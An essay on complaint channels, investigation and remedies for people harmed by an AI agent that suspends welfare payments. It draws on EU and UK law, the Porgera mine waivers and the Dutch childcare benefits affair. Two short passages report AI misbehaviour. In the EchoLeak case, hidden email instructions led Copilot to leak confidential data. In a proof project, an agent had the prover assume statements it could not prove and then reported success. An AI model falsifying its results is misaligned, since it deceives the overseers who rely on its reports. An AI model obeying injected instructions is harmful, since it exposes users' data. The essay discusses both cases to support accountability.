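The simplest solution is for every organisation in the chain to accept the complaint and forward it, with the deadline running from the day the first of them received it. Whoever owns the specification should always get a copy. The Working Group suggests that businesses use their leverage to make AI suppliers provide remedies or cooperate in them. A ministry has the most leverage before it signs the contract, so it should negotiate such a term then.

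A complaint can be short. "My money stopped in March while I was in hospital" is enough, with a name and contact details. The company can find the flag, the notice and the suspension in its own log, but it learns about the hospital stay only from the complaint. Requiring more would put the work on the person with the least information. For similar reasons, the Working Group recommends that businesses and public authorities, rather than individuals, carry the burden of proof for harms related to AI. An anonymous complaint can still help analysts, but the company can't repay someone it can't identify.

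### Channels open in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The complainant does not need to have been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its enforcement work, but the article gives the complainant no right to compensation or to a change in the system.

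Organisations can complain under Article 85 of the Act. Article 89 gives a narrower right, which lets companies that build on general-purpose AI models complain to the European AI Office about the models' developers. The Working Group criticised the Act in 2025 for not allowing public interest organisations to complain, but that criticism applies only to Article 89.

Article 86 would be more useful to the patient. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, people significantly affected by the decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke welfare benefits. Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems in decisions about people to tell those people.

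Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a claimant can complain to the authority about a welfare system but has few grounds for doing so, because the duty to notify people does not yet apply. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it is doubtful that a claimant could enforce it before then.

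Companies' own channels are mostly simpler. Chatbots commonly have a thumbs-down button or a form for reporting a bad answer. These can alert the developer to a fault, but they are designed for users and usually don't lead to a finding or remedy.

According to the Working Group, the consulting firm Accenture has a grievance procedure specifically for AI, which staff and other stakeholders can use to raise concerns about the deployment of AI systems, including effects on human rights. The evidence for this is thin, because the Working Group relies on a submission from another organisation, Hakakire Legal Consult, and gives no figures for complaints or remedies.

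| Channel | Who can use it | What they can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement | An authority that takes the complaint into account | Open, but most high-risk duties do not apply yet |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | Doubtful before December 2027 |
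| Chatbot feedback forms | Mainly users | A report to the developer, usually without a finding | Common |
| Accenture's AI procedure | Staff and other stakeholders | A hearing for their concern; no published results in the Working Group's account | In operation, according to a third party |

None of these channels entitles the patient to the missing payment or to a decision on the notice rule. The patient would have to get the money back through the ministry's ordinary appeal process or a court.

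### The UK committee's findings on remedy

The UK is outside the EU and has no AI Act of its own. The Joint Committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before it reported on 14 September 2026. It found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps between the many regulators will leave some people who suffer harm without redress. According to the summary of the evidence in Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, people often do not know that they can challenge the use of AI in a decision, and those who do may lack the information to do it effectively. These findings rest on testimony, so they don't show how many people are in this position.

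UK public bodies already use AI to detect benefit fraud (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), which is close to the payments example. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a law requiring organisations to state when they use AI systems with significant effects on people, and to explain clearly what the systems are for. It also wants one independent body to oversee AI and be the central point of contact for anyone with a concern about how AI is used (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The patient would then not have to work out which organisation was responsible.

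The government had until 14 November to reply. On 17 November, Ludlam and colleagues still described the reply as something to look out for, and no published reply is known as of early December. A House of Commons committee on business and technology has listed inadequate liability arrangements and routes to redress among ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

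### Who does not complain

Even when people know about a channel, some use it more than others. A district with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them, and researchers cannot tell which from the number of reports alone.

Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg found a way around this in *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (2023), a study of the service lines on which residents of US cities report problems such as fallen trees. Their method uses duplicate reports. Once a first resident has reported a tree, the city knows that it is there, and the pace of further reports shows how readily people in that place report. If $N$ more reports arrive in the $T$ days before the city deals with the tree, the reporting rate is roughly

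$$\lambda \approx \frac{N}{T},$$

and the first report will have taken about $1/\lambda$ days on average, provided that people report at a steady rate. At one report every two days, for example, a fallen tree waits about two days for its first report.

The researchers applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department and more than 900,000 reports to two departments in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even after the researchers controlled for incident characteristics. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates, a larger share of white residents and higher population density.

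Trees are an easy case because anyone who walks past can report one, whereas a suspended payment is visible only to one household, which may be afraid of annoying the office that pays it. Reporting of suspended payments is probably no more equal than reporting of trees, but nobody can use duplicate reports to measure the inequality. Eleven complaints could come from 22 affected patients if half of them complain, or from 110 if one in ten does. Analysts can try to correct for unequal reporting when they look for patterns, but the company can reduce the problem at intake by taking complaints through hospital social workers and advice centres.

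### Complaints written by AI

Generative AI has removed one of the old barriers to complaining, which was having to write a formal letter unaided. According to an article in the National Law Review, UK organisations that handle complaints report receiving more formal complaints, and longer ones, which often repeat the same point in different words. Some go to an organisation unconnected with the matter because an AI system named it. Court claims have included invented case law. Despite their length, many of these documents lack the dates and events an investigator needs.

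The article gives no figures and is written from the point of view of the organisations that receive complaints, so the size of the increase is unclear. It stresses that the use of AI does not indicate whether a complaint is justified, and that organisations should handle such complaints like any others. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is among the bodies that have issued guidance on them.

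Some of the increase may be good news, because claimants who struggle with written English can now send clear letters. The people who gain most from this probably used to stay silent, and a company that rejected letters because they looked AI-written would shut them out again.

Other filters have a similar effect. The National Law Review article points out that court fees, which start at £35 for claims of up to £300, can effectively filter out AI-written claims. Some people are exempt, but for anyone else whose income has just stopped, £35 may be a week's food. A word limit disadvantages people with complicated cases. Rejecting misaddressed complaints penalises people for not knowing a supply chain they had no way to learn about.

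One advantage of a grievance mechanism over a court is that complainants don't have to make a legal argument, so intake staff can ignore invented citations. Staff need to know who lost a payment, roughly when, and what the company doesn't know about the circumstances. If a ten-page letter leaves that out, a short phone call can usually fill the gap. Staff can then compare the answers with the log, so a thousand copies of a letter about payments that the agent never stopped would not create a false pattern. Someone should still look at a sample of the complaints that don't match the log, in case the log is wrong.

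## Investigating a complaint and finding which part of the system failed

Once staff have matched a complaint with the log, someone has to decide whether the complaint is justified. The payments company has the logs and engineers to do this, but the complaint is about the company itself. The Guiding Principles therefore favour dialogue, and the United Nations commentary to Principle 31 adds that if the two sides need a ruling, an independent third party should give it.

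The patient and the company may quickly agree through dialogue that the letter went to an empty home and that the company should restore the payment. They are less likely to establish why this happened, and the patient has little reason to care, since the money comes back either way. But the revision loop depends on the cause, so someone other than the company should also be able to check the finding about the cause.

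### Who should decide

The commentary to Principle 29 allows a company to use an external expert or body that both sides accept. The table compares two external arrangements with an internal panel, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Decision-maker | Cost | Access to logs | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal panel | Low, because the staff already know the system | Immediate and complete | Weak, because the company judges its own software |
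| External expert for a single case | High per case, because each new expert has to learn the system | Depends on what the company agrees to hand over | Better, though an expert who wants more work has a reason to please whoever pays |
| Standing outside body | High to set up, lower per case as it gains experience | Good if a law or contract guarantees it, otherwise slow | Strongest, if its funding doesn't depend on its findings |

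The company can combine these by having an internal team collect the evidence, resolve the complaints that the company accepts, and send disputed ones to a standing body. That body should also re-examine a random sample of the accepted complaints, because a company can pay a claimant promptly and still record whichever cause of the failure suits it.

Such a body could build on existing institutions. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reports that a few states have begun to set up digital rights units within their human rights institutions, with the expertise to handle complaints about AI. A ministry could use its contract with the company to give such a unit access to the logs.

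OHCHR's 2020 report recommends joint investigations, in which both sides establish the facts. Here, the company's engineer and the claimant's adviser could go through the log together. The report also recommends consulting complainants before appointing a third party and giving them a way to challenge the result.

### What the investigator needs to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the evidence investigators need when an AI agent causes harm: activity logs covering every component, documentation that includes the exact version and a record of changes, and details of the tools the agent used. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook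 the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Without the logs, outsiders can't judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

For the payments agent, the investigator needs the log entries for the flag, the notice and the suspension, and the mail service's records. The investigator also needs to know which versions of the agent and the gate were running. The gate is the small program that refuses a suspension when the log shows no notice. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, adds to this list the agent's credentials and a record of how people delegated tasks to it.

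The company also has to keep the logs long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. Under such a policy, the evidence would be gone if a claimant complained after six weeks in hospital. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as financial decisions. Longer storage reduces privacy, because the logs contain details about thousands of people who will never complain. The company could limit this harm by keeping the bare sequence of events and the version numbers for years and deleting the rest sooner.

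Investigating a complaint about a verified system also requires the specification in force at the time, the proof, and a list of everything the proof assumes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) offers a model for that list. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote security software, and a proof tool proved 49,280 statements about the code. Philipp lists what the proofs assume, for example that the specification matches the published standard and that the compiler translates the code correctly.

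An investigator should also check the proof for statements assumed without proof. Early in the project, an agent that could not prove some statements told the tool to assume them and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this.

### The burden of proof

The main argument for making the company carry the burden of proof is that it holds nearly all of this evidence. The Working Group recommends putting the burden on businesses and public authorities, partly because individuals have difficulty documenting and quantifying harms from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe before deployment. If a complaint fails whenever evidence is missing, a company also benefits from keeping poor logs.

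The objection is that a company can't disprove what happened in somebody's home. It has no record of the hospital stay, and now that AI has made complaints easy to write, it could face thousands of claims it can't refute. If the company loses cases because it can't answer them, or pays because that is cheaper than investigating, upheld complaints will accumulate without anyone having established their causes. Analysts using those complaints to revise the specification might then blame the rule for harms it didn't cause.

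Splitting the burden of proof between the claimant and the company would deal with most of this. The claimant gives a plausible account of the loss and the circumstances only they know, with a letter from the hospital if there is one. The company then has to show what its system did and why. If it can't, the claimant gets the remedy, but the investigator records the cause as unknown and doesn't count the case as evidence against the rule. A company with many unknown causes has a problem with its logs and should fix that first.

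Trade secrets should not block an investigation. The Working Group wants algorithmic transparency to take precedence over them in procurement, especially where the risk to human rights is high. An investigator can also read sensitive documents in confidence.

### Five versions of the hospital case

The investigator can then use the evidence to work out what failed. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) observes that any successful attack on a system with a security proof must contradict at least one of the proof's hypotheses, which may be implicit. Similarly, if a verified system does something its specification forbids, one of the proof's assumptions must have been false, but if the specification does not forbid the harm, every assumption may have been true.

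The investigator first asks whether anyone wronged the claimant. Suppose the patient read the notice on the ward and did not reply, the discrepancy was real, and the law allowed the suspension. Then no one wronged the patient, and nothing in the system needs to change. The company still owes the patient a clear explanation of the reasons for the suspension and how to appeal.

If the complainant was wronged, the next step is to check whether the system was running under the conditions the proof assumed. Suppose the proof assumed that human caseworkers handle the claims of everyone registered as a hospital patient, and the ministry switched that arrangement off during a backlog. The drafters had provided for hospital patients through the arrangement rather than in the specification. The ministry should restore it or stop using the agent for these claims. If the ministry wants the agent to handle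 them, the engineers need a proof that covers the wider use, and perhaps a new specification.

The company can also make the system check whether its assumed conditions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest run-time monitoring, which could do this. For self-driving cars, they also suggest a smaller core specification that still applies outside the assumed conditions. The payments agent's core specification could forbid all suspensions.

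If the conditions held, the investigator compares the rule with the log and then with what actually happened. Let $\varphi$ be the rule, $\tau$ the logged trace and $\tau^*$ the actual trace, where $\tau \models \varphi$ means that $\tau$ satisfies $\varphi$.

Suppose the log shows a flag and a suspension with no notice in between, so that $\tau \not\models \varphi$. Then the system broke its specification, perhaps because somebody installed an unverified update to the gate. The fault is unlikely to be in the verified code itself. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in a compiler with a machine-checked proof, and none was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. An investigator should likewise look first at the places where the gate connects to unverified software. The company has to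 repair the fault, verify the version it actually runs and search the log for other people affected, but it doesn't need to change the rule.

Suppose the log does show a notice, but a printer jammed and the letter never left the building. The software had recorded the notice as sent when it passed the letter to the printer. Here $\tau \models \varphi$ but $\tau^* \not\models \varphi$. The system obeyed its specification within the world model, but the model was wrong because it equated an order to send a letter with a letter in the post. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) gives similar examples for verified computer chips, which still depend on correct installation and correct data. The engineers still don't need to change the rule. They could have the software record a notice only after the postal service has scanned the letter, correct the world model to match, and run the verifier again.

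The last case is the original one, in which the letter reached the home while the patient was in hospital. The log is accurate, and both $\tau$ and $\tau^*$ satisfy the rule. The specification permitted the harm, and repairing the software or the world model would not make the rule forbid it. Of the five diagnoses, only this one leads directly to an amendment.

Gaps like this are common even in software, where intentions are easier to state than in welfare policy. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write formal specifications for real software repairs, and only 56 per cent passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered part of the required behaviour and left the rest unconstrained, as the notice rule does. The researchers also point out that no proof can guarantee that a specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language.

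Philipp describes a case in which an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The fault showed up only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with independently written software. Complaints can similarly expose gaps in the notice rule.

### Where the world model ends and the specification begins

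Which of these last two diagnoses applies depends on the wording of the rule. If the rule required the claimant to have *received* the notice, and the world model assumed that people receive letters two days after posting, the same hospital stay would reveal an error in the world model. The drafters of the actual rule probably made much the same assumption, but they never wrote it down, so the world model contains no such assumption for the engineers to correct.

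Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, deal with this ambiguity in machine-learning systems generally. They start from a relation that is standard in requirements engineering,

$$D, S \models R,$$

which says that under assumptions $D$ about the surroundings, a system that behaves according to $S$ meets the requirements $R$ of the people concerned. A failure may show that the assumptions are incomplete, that the requirements are badly stated, or that $S$ does too little to secure them. The repair can therefore be to the assumptions, the requirements or the system.

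For the payments agent, $R$ is that people get a chance to respond before they lose their income, and $S$ includes the notice rule. The faulty assumption in $D$ is that a letter informs the person it is addressed to. An investigator could reasonably blame either the assumption or the rule. In practice, it is more useful to focus on the rule, because the company can change it but cannot get hospital patients to read letters delivered to their homes.

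An investigator should keep looking after finding one fault, because Ezell and colleagues treat incidents as the result of a chain of causes. For example, a printer may have jammed on the day a hospital patient's notice was due, while the rule about notices also had a gap. Repairing the printer would leave that gap in place for the next patient.

### How the diagnosis goes wrong

If the company blames the people who use the system or depend on it, its findings may be true but of little use. It could find, for example, that the patient should have asked a neighbour to open the post, or that a caseworker should have noticed the hospital stay. Ezell and colleagues point to a classification that aviation investigators use, which has four levels of cause: a person's unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision and the organisation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that an agent can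 faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user. If a tired caseworker can suspend four hundred payments with one mistaken instruction, retraining the caseworker will not remove the danger.

Blaming the deployer, here the ministry, is easier to defend because deployers sometimes use systems outside their intended conditions. But a company that writes those conditions also decides which harms fall outside them. The method of Bennaceur and colleagues has the same weakness because it sets aside failures outside the intended operating domain. That makes sense for an automatic braking system in extreme fog. But if the payments agent's manual excluded "claimants who are temporarily absent", every hospital case would be the ministry's fault. A condition should therefore count against the ministry only if the company disclosed it to the ministry before the harm and the ministry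 had a practical way to check it.

Deployers also avoid responsibility. The Working Group cites Spain's football league, which was fined for allegedly failing to assess the data protection risks of biometric systems in stadiums. The league contested the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the data.

The opposite mistake is to call every harm a specification error. A narrow specification permits almost all harms because it doesn't mention them. Suppose the tax office mixes up two people's records, and the agent flags the wrong person, sends a proper notice and suspends the payment. The notice rule permits this, but the tax office needs to correct its records, and a stricter notice rule might only delay the suspension. Before recommending an amendment, the investigator should be able to say what the rule ought to have forbidden, in terms of events that the system can observe.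 In the hospital case, that could be suspending a payment without any sign that someone had received the notice. The drafters should then work out whether such a rule would be wise.

Complainants are unlikely to catch these mistakes, because most will get their money back whatever the diagnosis. The right to challenge a diagnosis should therefore extend to anyone who could have requested a review of the rule, such as an advice centre or a hospital social worker.

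### The objection that this privatises justice

One objection to company grievance mechanisms, even when the investigation is careful, is that they privatise justice. The company designs the procedure, pays for it and often chooses who decides. The findings set no precedent, and a dispute that ends within the company's procedure never reaches a judge who could declare the whole practice unlawful. The objection is especially strong for the payments agent, because a private company would be judging whether the state may stop somebody's income.

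The main safeguard is that the mechanism must not block access to the courts, as the United Nations commentary to Principle 29 requires. OHCHR's 2020 report adds that nobody should have to give up other routes to a remedy in order to use the mechanism, and that dissatisfied complainants should be able to withdraw and go elsewhere. (Settlements that include a waiver of legal claims raise a separate problem, which belongs with remedies.)

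Claimants can lose their chance to go to court if the deadline passes while the company investigates. The company should tell them on the first day how long they have to appeal, and the law could pause the deadline during the investigation. Claimants should also receive the log and the investigator's findings in a form they can use in court. A company's finding that no wrong was done should never settle whether the claimant was entitled to the money, because that decision belongs to the ministry or a tribunal.

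These safeguards answer much of the objection, but an effective complaint channel will still divert some cases from the courts, including a few that would have produced important rulings. But a tribunal can restore the patient's payment without asking why an unopened letter counted as notice. When a tribunal finds a suspension unlawful, the investigator should therefore treat the ruling as an upheld complaint and look for the cause.

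## Remedying the person harmed

When an investigator upholds the hospital patient's complaint, the company owes the patient a remedy, whether or not the notice rule changes. Resuming the payment is the obvious first step. But by then the rent may be two months late and the landlord may have begun eviction proceedings, so the missing money alone may not put the patient back where they were.

### Five forms of remedy

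United Nations principles on reparation for gross human rights violations list five forms: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. In *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2017), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights used the same list to describe effective remedies for harm by companies. It argued that people should be able to claim a "bouquet of remedies", because a single remedy may not repair all of the harm and because remedies have different purposes. For example, a fine may deter a company from repeating a harm, but it doesn't compensate the people harmed.

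*Restitution* gives back what the person lost. For the patient, this means paying the arrears and, if the discrepancy was a mistake, removing the flag from every record that contains it. Otherwise another system might copy the flag, and the payment could stop again.

*Compensation* covers losses that restitution can't undo, such as late-rent charges and distress. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that it is the remedy people most often seek and obtain for abuses by business. Compensation should be proportional to the gravity of the harm.

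*Rehabilitation* includes medical and psychological care as well as legal and social services. The patient might need a debt adviser who can negotiate with the landlord. Someone whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion might need psychiatric treatment.

*Satisfaction* includes stopping the abuse, establishing the truth, apologising and punishing those responsible. The patient should get a plain account of what the agent did and an apology from a person with some authority over the agent. Companies often hesitate to apologise because they fear claimants will use the apology in court. The Working Group therefore suggests laws that encourage apologies without shielding companies from genuine claims.

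*Guarantees of non-repetition* are changes that stop the harm from happening again, to the same person or to others. They can be new contract terms, compliance programmes or legal reforms. An amendment to a safety specification also counts as one.

### Why an amendment does not settle the complaint

An amendment mostly benefits people other than the one who complained. A better notice rule would protect claimants the agent flags next year, but it would help the patient who complained only if another notice arrived while the patient was away from home. The amendment alone would still leave the patient with the late-rent charges and no explanation of what went wrong.

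This is why the remedy can't wait for the drafters, who may need months. If they conclude that every stricter rule would do more harm than good, they will keep the current one, but the patient's claim will be just as strong. The company also owes a remedy to the other harmed people it finds in its log, since a new rule doesn't make up for payments that stopped last year.

Other patients remain exposed while the drafters work. The Working Group points out that remedies can also be provisional, like a court injunction that prevents harm while a case continues. The company could similarly send every suspension to a human caseworker if the claimant hasn't replied to the notice.

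The opposite failure is to pay people one by one and leave the rule alone, which is cheaper for the company when fewer people complain. Suppose that each upheld complaint costs the company £500, and that revising the rule and verifying the system again would cost £100,000. At eleven upheld complaints a quarter, the company pays £5,500, so the revision would take about four and a half years to pay for itself. If those eleven are a tenth of the patients affected, and all 110 complained and were compensated, it would pay for itself in under six months.

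Lawsuits show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements. It concluded that damages alone had not ended entrenched practices in the tobacco, pharmaceutical and e-cigarette industries, and that companies can easily absorb such payments when profits are high. Some of the authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies, so they have an interest in stronger remedies, but that doesn't invalidate their point about incentives.

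As a partial solution, the company could add the total it has paid for each cause to its public register of harms. The ministry could then see how much the company had paid for harms caused by a single gap in a rule, and ask why the gap was still there.

### Waivers at the Porgera gold mine

A company that pays a remedy may want something in return, usually a waiver (a promise not to sue). The best-documented example comes from the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea, where security guards had raped and otherwise assaulted local women for years. The Canadian company Barrick Gold, the mine's majority owner from 2006 to 2015, opened a remedy programme for these women in October 2012.

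*In Search of Justice* (2018), a study that Barrick commissioned from the consultancy BSR, reports that women filed 253 claims, of which 137 were eligible, and that 119 women settled through the programme. Each received about 20,000 kina (roughly $8,000 in 2013) and a package of services that could include medical care, counselling, school fees and business training. Another eleven women left the programme and negotiated through lawyers from EarthRights International, an American non-governmental organisation. They settled in April 2015 on confidential terms, but local people told BSR that each received 200,000 kina in total. Barrick later paid the 119 women a further 30,000 kina each, bringing their payments to about a quarter of that reported sum.

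To receive the package, a woman had to give up any civil claim against Barrick over the assault, in any country, though she could still pursue criminal charges against the attacker. *Righting Wrongs?*, an assessment led by Knuckey and Giannini (2015) for human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard, was based on a three-year investigation. It credited Barrick with offering a remedy that many of the women would otherwise have been unlikely to get, but concluded that the waiver was improper and that Barrick should rescind it. Many women felt compelled to sign because they had no alternative or knew of none, and the legal adviser provided for them worked in the programme's office and on its payroll. EarthRights International reported that, as far as it knew, only its own clients had refused to sign.

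Enodo Rights, which carried out another assessment with Barrick's funding, judged the compensation more favourably. *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016), its summary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called the remedies "equitable, even generous" under international law. It also found that the process had failed to protect the claimants adequately and had left many of them "disaffected, stigmatized and abused". According to BSR, Enodo found serious errors in the legal advice but concluded that the waiver had not harmed the women's right to a remedy, given what they eventually received. EarthRights International objected that assessments are always biased towards the company that hires the assessors.

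Barrick Gold cited Enodo's findings in its defence and argued that the payments were far higher than international precedent. Barrick said it had decided on the extra 30,000 kina with the programme's independent experts. The 119 women asked for another 150,000 kina each and took their case to the UN Working Group in November 2016. In 2018 Barrick did not intend to pay more cash, while BSR recommended that the mine talk to the women about what they still needed.

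The women compared their payments with what the other eleven got, while Enodo used what a tribunal might award. If the local reports are right, those eleven, who kept the right to sue and had lawyers to use it, received four times as much. Part of the larger sum was for taking part in mediation, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the waiver was worth a lot to Barrick.

Money was also a poor remedy for some of the women. Male relatives took much of the cash, sometimes by force, as women's rights experts had warned they would. Many women told BSR that they never received all the promised services.

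The argument for allowing waivers is that companies may pay sooner and more generously if payment ends the dispute. OHCHR partly accepted this in its opinion on Porgera. It said that a company complaint channel should avoid imposing waivers as far as possible, but that international standards don't forbid them and companies may have reasons to want finality.

For the payments agent, a waiver seems unnecessary. A court could deduct what the company has already paid from any later award, so the company wouldn't pay twice for the same loss. Without a waiver, the patient could still sue over an eviction that nobody foresaw. If the company insists on a waiver for a large settlement, an independent lawyer should first explain it to the claimant. The waiver should cover only losses the claimant knows about, and should never stop anyone from requesting a review of the rule.

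### The Dutch childcare benefits scheme

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is closer to the payments example. The Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, and some lost their jobs or homes as a result. Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023. The figures below come from two announcements by the Dutch government (Rijksoverheid), *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) and *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

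| Group | Number of people | Position in February or March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for compensation | About 69,000 | All had received a full assessment |
| Recognised as victims | Over 43,000 | Each received at least €30,000 |
| Objecting to their assessment | About 7,400 | Awaiting a decision |
| Claimed further damage, such as a lost home | About 19,000 | About 3,300 had received compensation |
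| Waiting for the committee that calculates actual damage | About 9,000 | At its current pace, it would need another 15 years |

Recognised parents received an average of €40,400 from the standard assessments, according to figures given to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The scheme also cleared nearly all the debts that parents had built up during the affair. The government has set aside €11.7 billion in total, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, nearly seven times the average award. The difference presumably covers debts, payments to children, further damage, support and administration.

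Calculating each person's loss was far too slow. The government therefore asked the 9,000 people in the queue to choose between two faster routes, which offer standard amounts for different kinds of loss and end in a settlement agreement. One is an online service and the other is a foundation that first listens to the parent's story. People whose losses don't fit the standard amounts can still ask for an individual calculation afterwards, though it may produce a lower sum.

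Even the faster routes are behind schedule. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported in September 2026 that the foundation was handling about 300 requests a month but needed to handle at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose the foundation, although its offers take about three months and the online service can make one within a month. This may be because people want somebody to hear them out, which is part of what satisfaction means.

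A court ruling on 25 November 2026 showed that a standard payment may not settle what the state owes. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes three children whose mother had already received €197,092 and who had each received between €6,000 and €8,000 under a separate scheme. The court in The Hague treated those smaller sums as a helping hand rather than compensation for actual damage, and held the state liable to the children as well. The authority had kept deducting old debts from new benefits, which pushed the whole family into serious financial trouble, and had given too little weight to the children's interests. The court considered the case exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on it. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put parliamentary questions about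 the ruling to the government on 3 December.

The payments company could learn from this by paying the arrears and a standard sum within days, and calculating losses individually only when they are unusually large. It should also ask who else depended on the payment. Speed probably matters most, because a patient who gets the money back in the first week may never fall behind with the rent.

### What people ask of AI companies beyond money

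People who sue AI companies increasingly ask courts to order changes to the product. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Besides damages, they asked for an order requiring ChatGPT to automatically end any conversation that turns to methods of self-harm or suicide, and for quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026 and expects them to join a group of coordinated cases in San Francisco.

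Chapman and colleagues recommend banning design features that contribute to the harm, such as chatbot replies that manipulate people emotionally to keep them talking. Where a ban for everyone would go too far, they recommend safer defaults, because most people never change them. For minors, the default chatbot should not imitate a human. They leave out two familiar remedies, consent requests and staff training. People tire of consent requests and stop reading them, and staff training, though common in American privacy settlements, has not been shown to change how companies design products.

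Settlements in other cases have required design changes. The video game company Epic Games had to turn off voice and text chat for children by default. A settlement with the e-cigarette company JUUL limited how much a customer could buy, to make reselling to minors harder. Opioid manufacturers had to stop rewarding staff for selling more opioids. There is less precedent for chatbots. The first suit against a chatbot company was settled before trial, so the court never had to decide how the chatbot should behave.

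A change that claimants ask for can also be a mistake. Ending a conversation automatically could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, or cut off a nurse asking about overdoses for work. Handing the conversation to a trained person might be safer, but it would cost more and raise privacy concerns. A court that hears from one bereaved family has the same problem as a company that settles the notice rule with one patient, because its order will affect many people it hasn't heard from.

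### Making an ordered change checkable

An order to "take reasonable steps to protect vulnerable users" is nearly impossible to check, because the company and its critics can both claim to be right. An order to automatically end conversations that turn to suicide methods is easier to check, but it has two parts that call for different kinds of evidence. A classifier has to recognise the topic, and then the software has to end the conversation. Engineers could plausibly prove that the software always ends the conversation once the classifier flags it, but they can only measure how often the classifier is right.

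Suppose testers run 1,000 conversations about suicide methods and the classifier recognises 970. The proof then does not cover the other 30. Testers also need to know how often the classifier ends harmless conversations, since a classifier that raised an alarm every time would recognise all 1,000. Chapman and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of error for systems that check users' ages, and the same reasoning applies here.

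Chapman and colleagues also recommend an independent monitor who can inspect internal records, interview employees and supervise audits. The audits should follow the company's product cycle, because a finding about one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next, and the auditors should gain nothing from certifying compliance. Outside evidence, such as repeated user surveys that don't rely on the company's data, is also useful. A public archive of internal documents, like the one that followed the American tobacco settlements, lets researchers find things the monitor missed. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that monitors of American police departments have had uneven results, and that companies can follow the terms of an order while avoiding its purpose.

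The notice rule shows that this can happen without bad faith, since the rule was easy to check and the agent followed it perfectly. An order therefore needs a measure of the outcome as well as a precise instruction. For the payments agent, the measure could be the number of people who lose a payment while in hospital. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* takes a similar view of a settlement between Meta and a group of American states, which sets binding requirements for protecting young users. The institute wants the settlement's overseers to focus on whether the risks to young people measurably fall.

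Chapman and colleagues recommend that companies exempt a group of users from design changes for at least twelve months, so that researchers can compare them with everyone else. This would be hard to justify for the notice rule, because the ministry would knowingly leave some hospital patients under the old rule, which had already cost others their income. It makes more sense for a new feature whose effects nobody knows. If the ministry has to introduce the new rule office by office anyway, it could compare the offices that have it with those still waiting, without delaying anyone's protection for the experiment.

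## Finding patterns across many complaints

The hospital patient should get the missing payments back even if nobody else has had the same problem. Whether the company should change the notice rule depends more on how many other people have lost payments in the same way, and on who they are.

### When one complaint is enough

The hospital patient's trace alone proves that the notice rule has a gap, because it satisfied the rule and still ended in the kind of harm the drafters wanted to prevent. More traces like it would only show how common the problem is.

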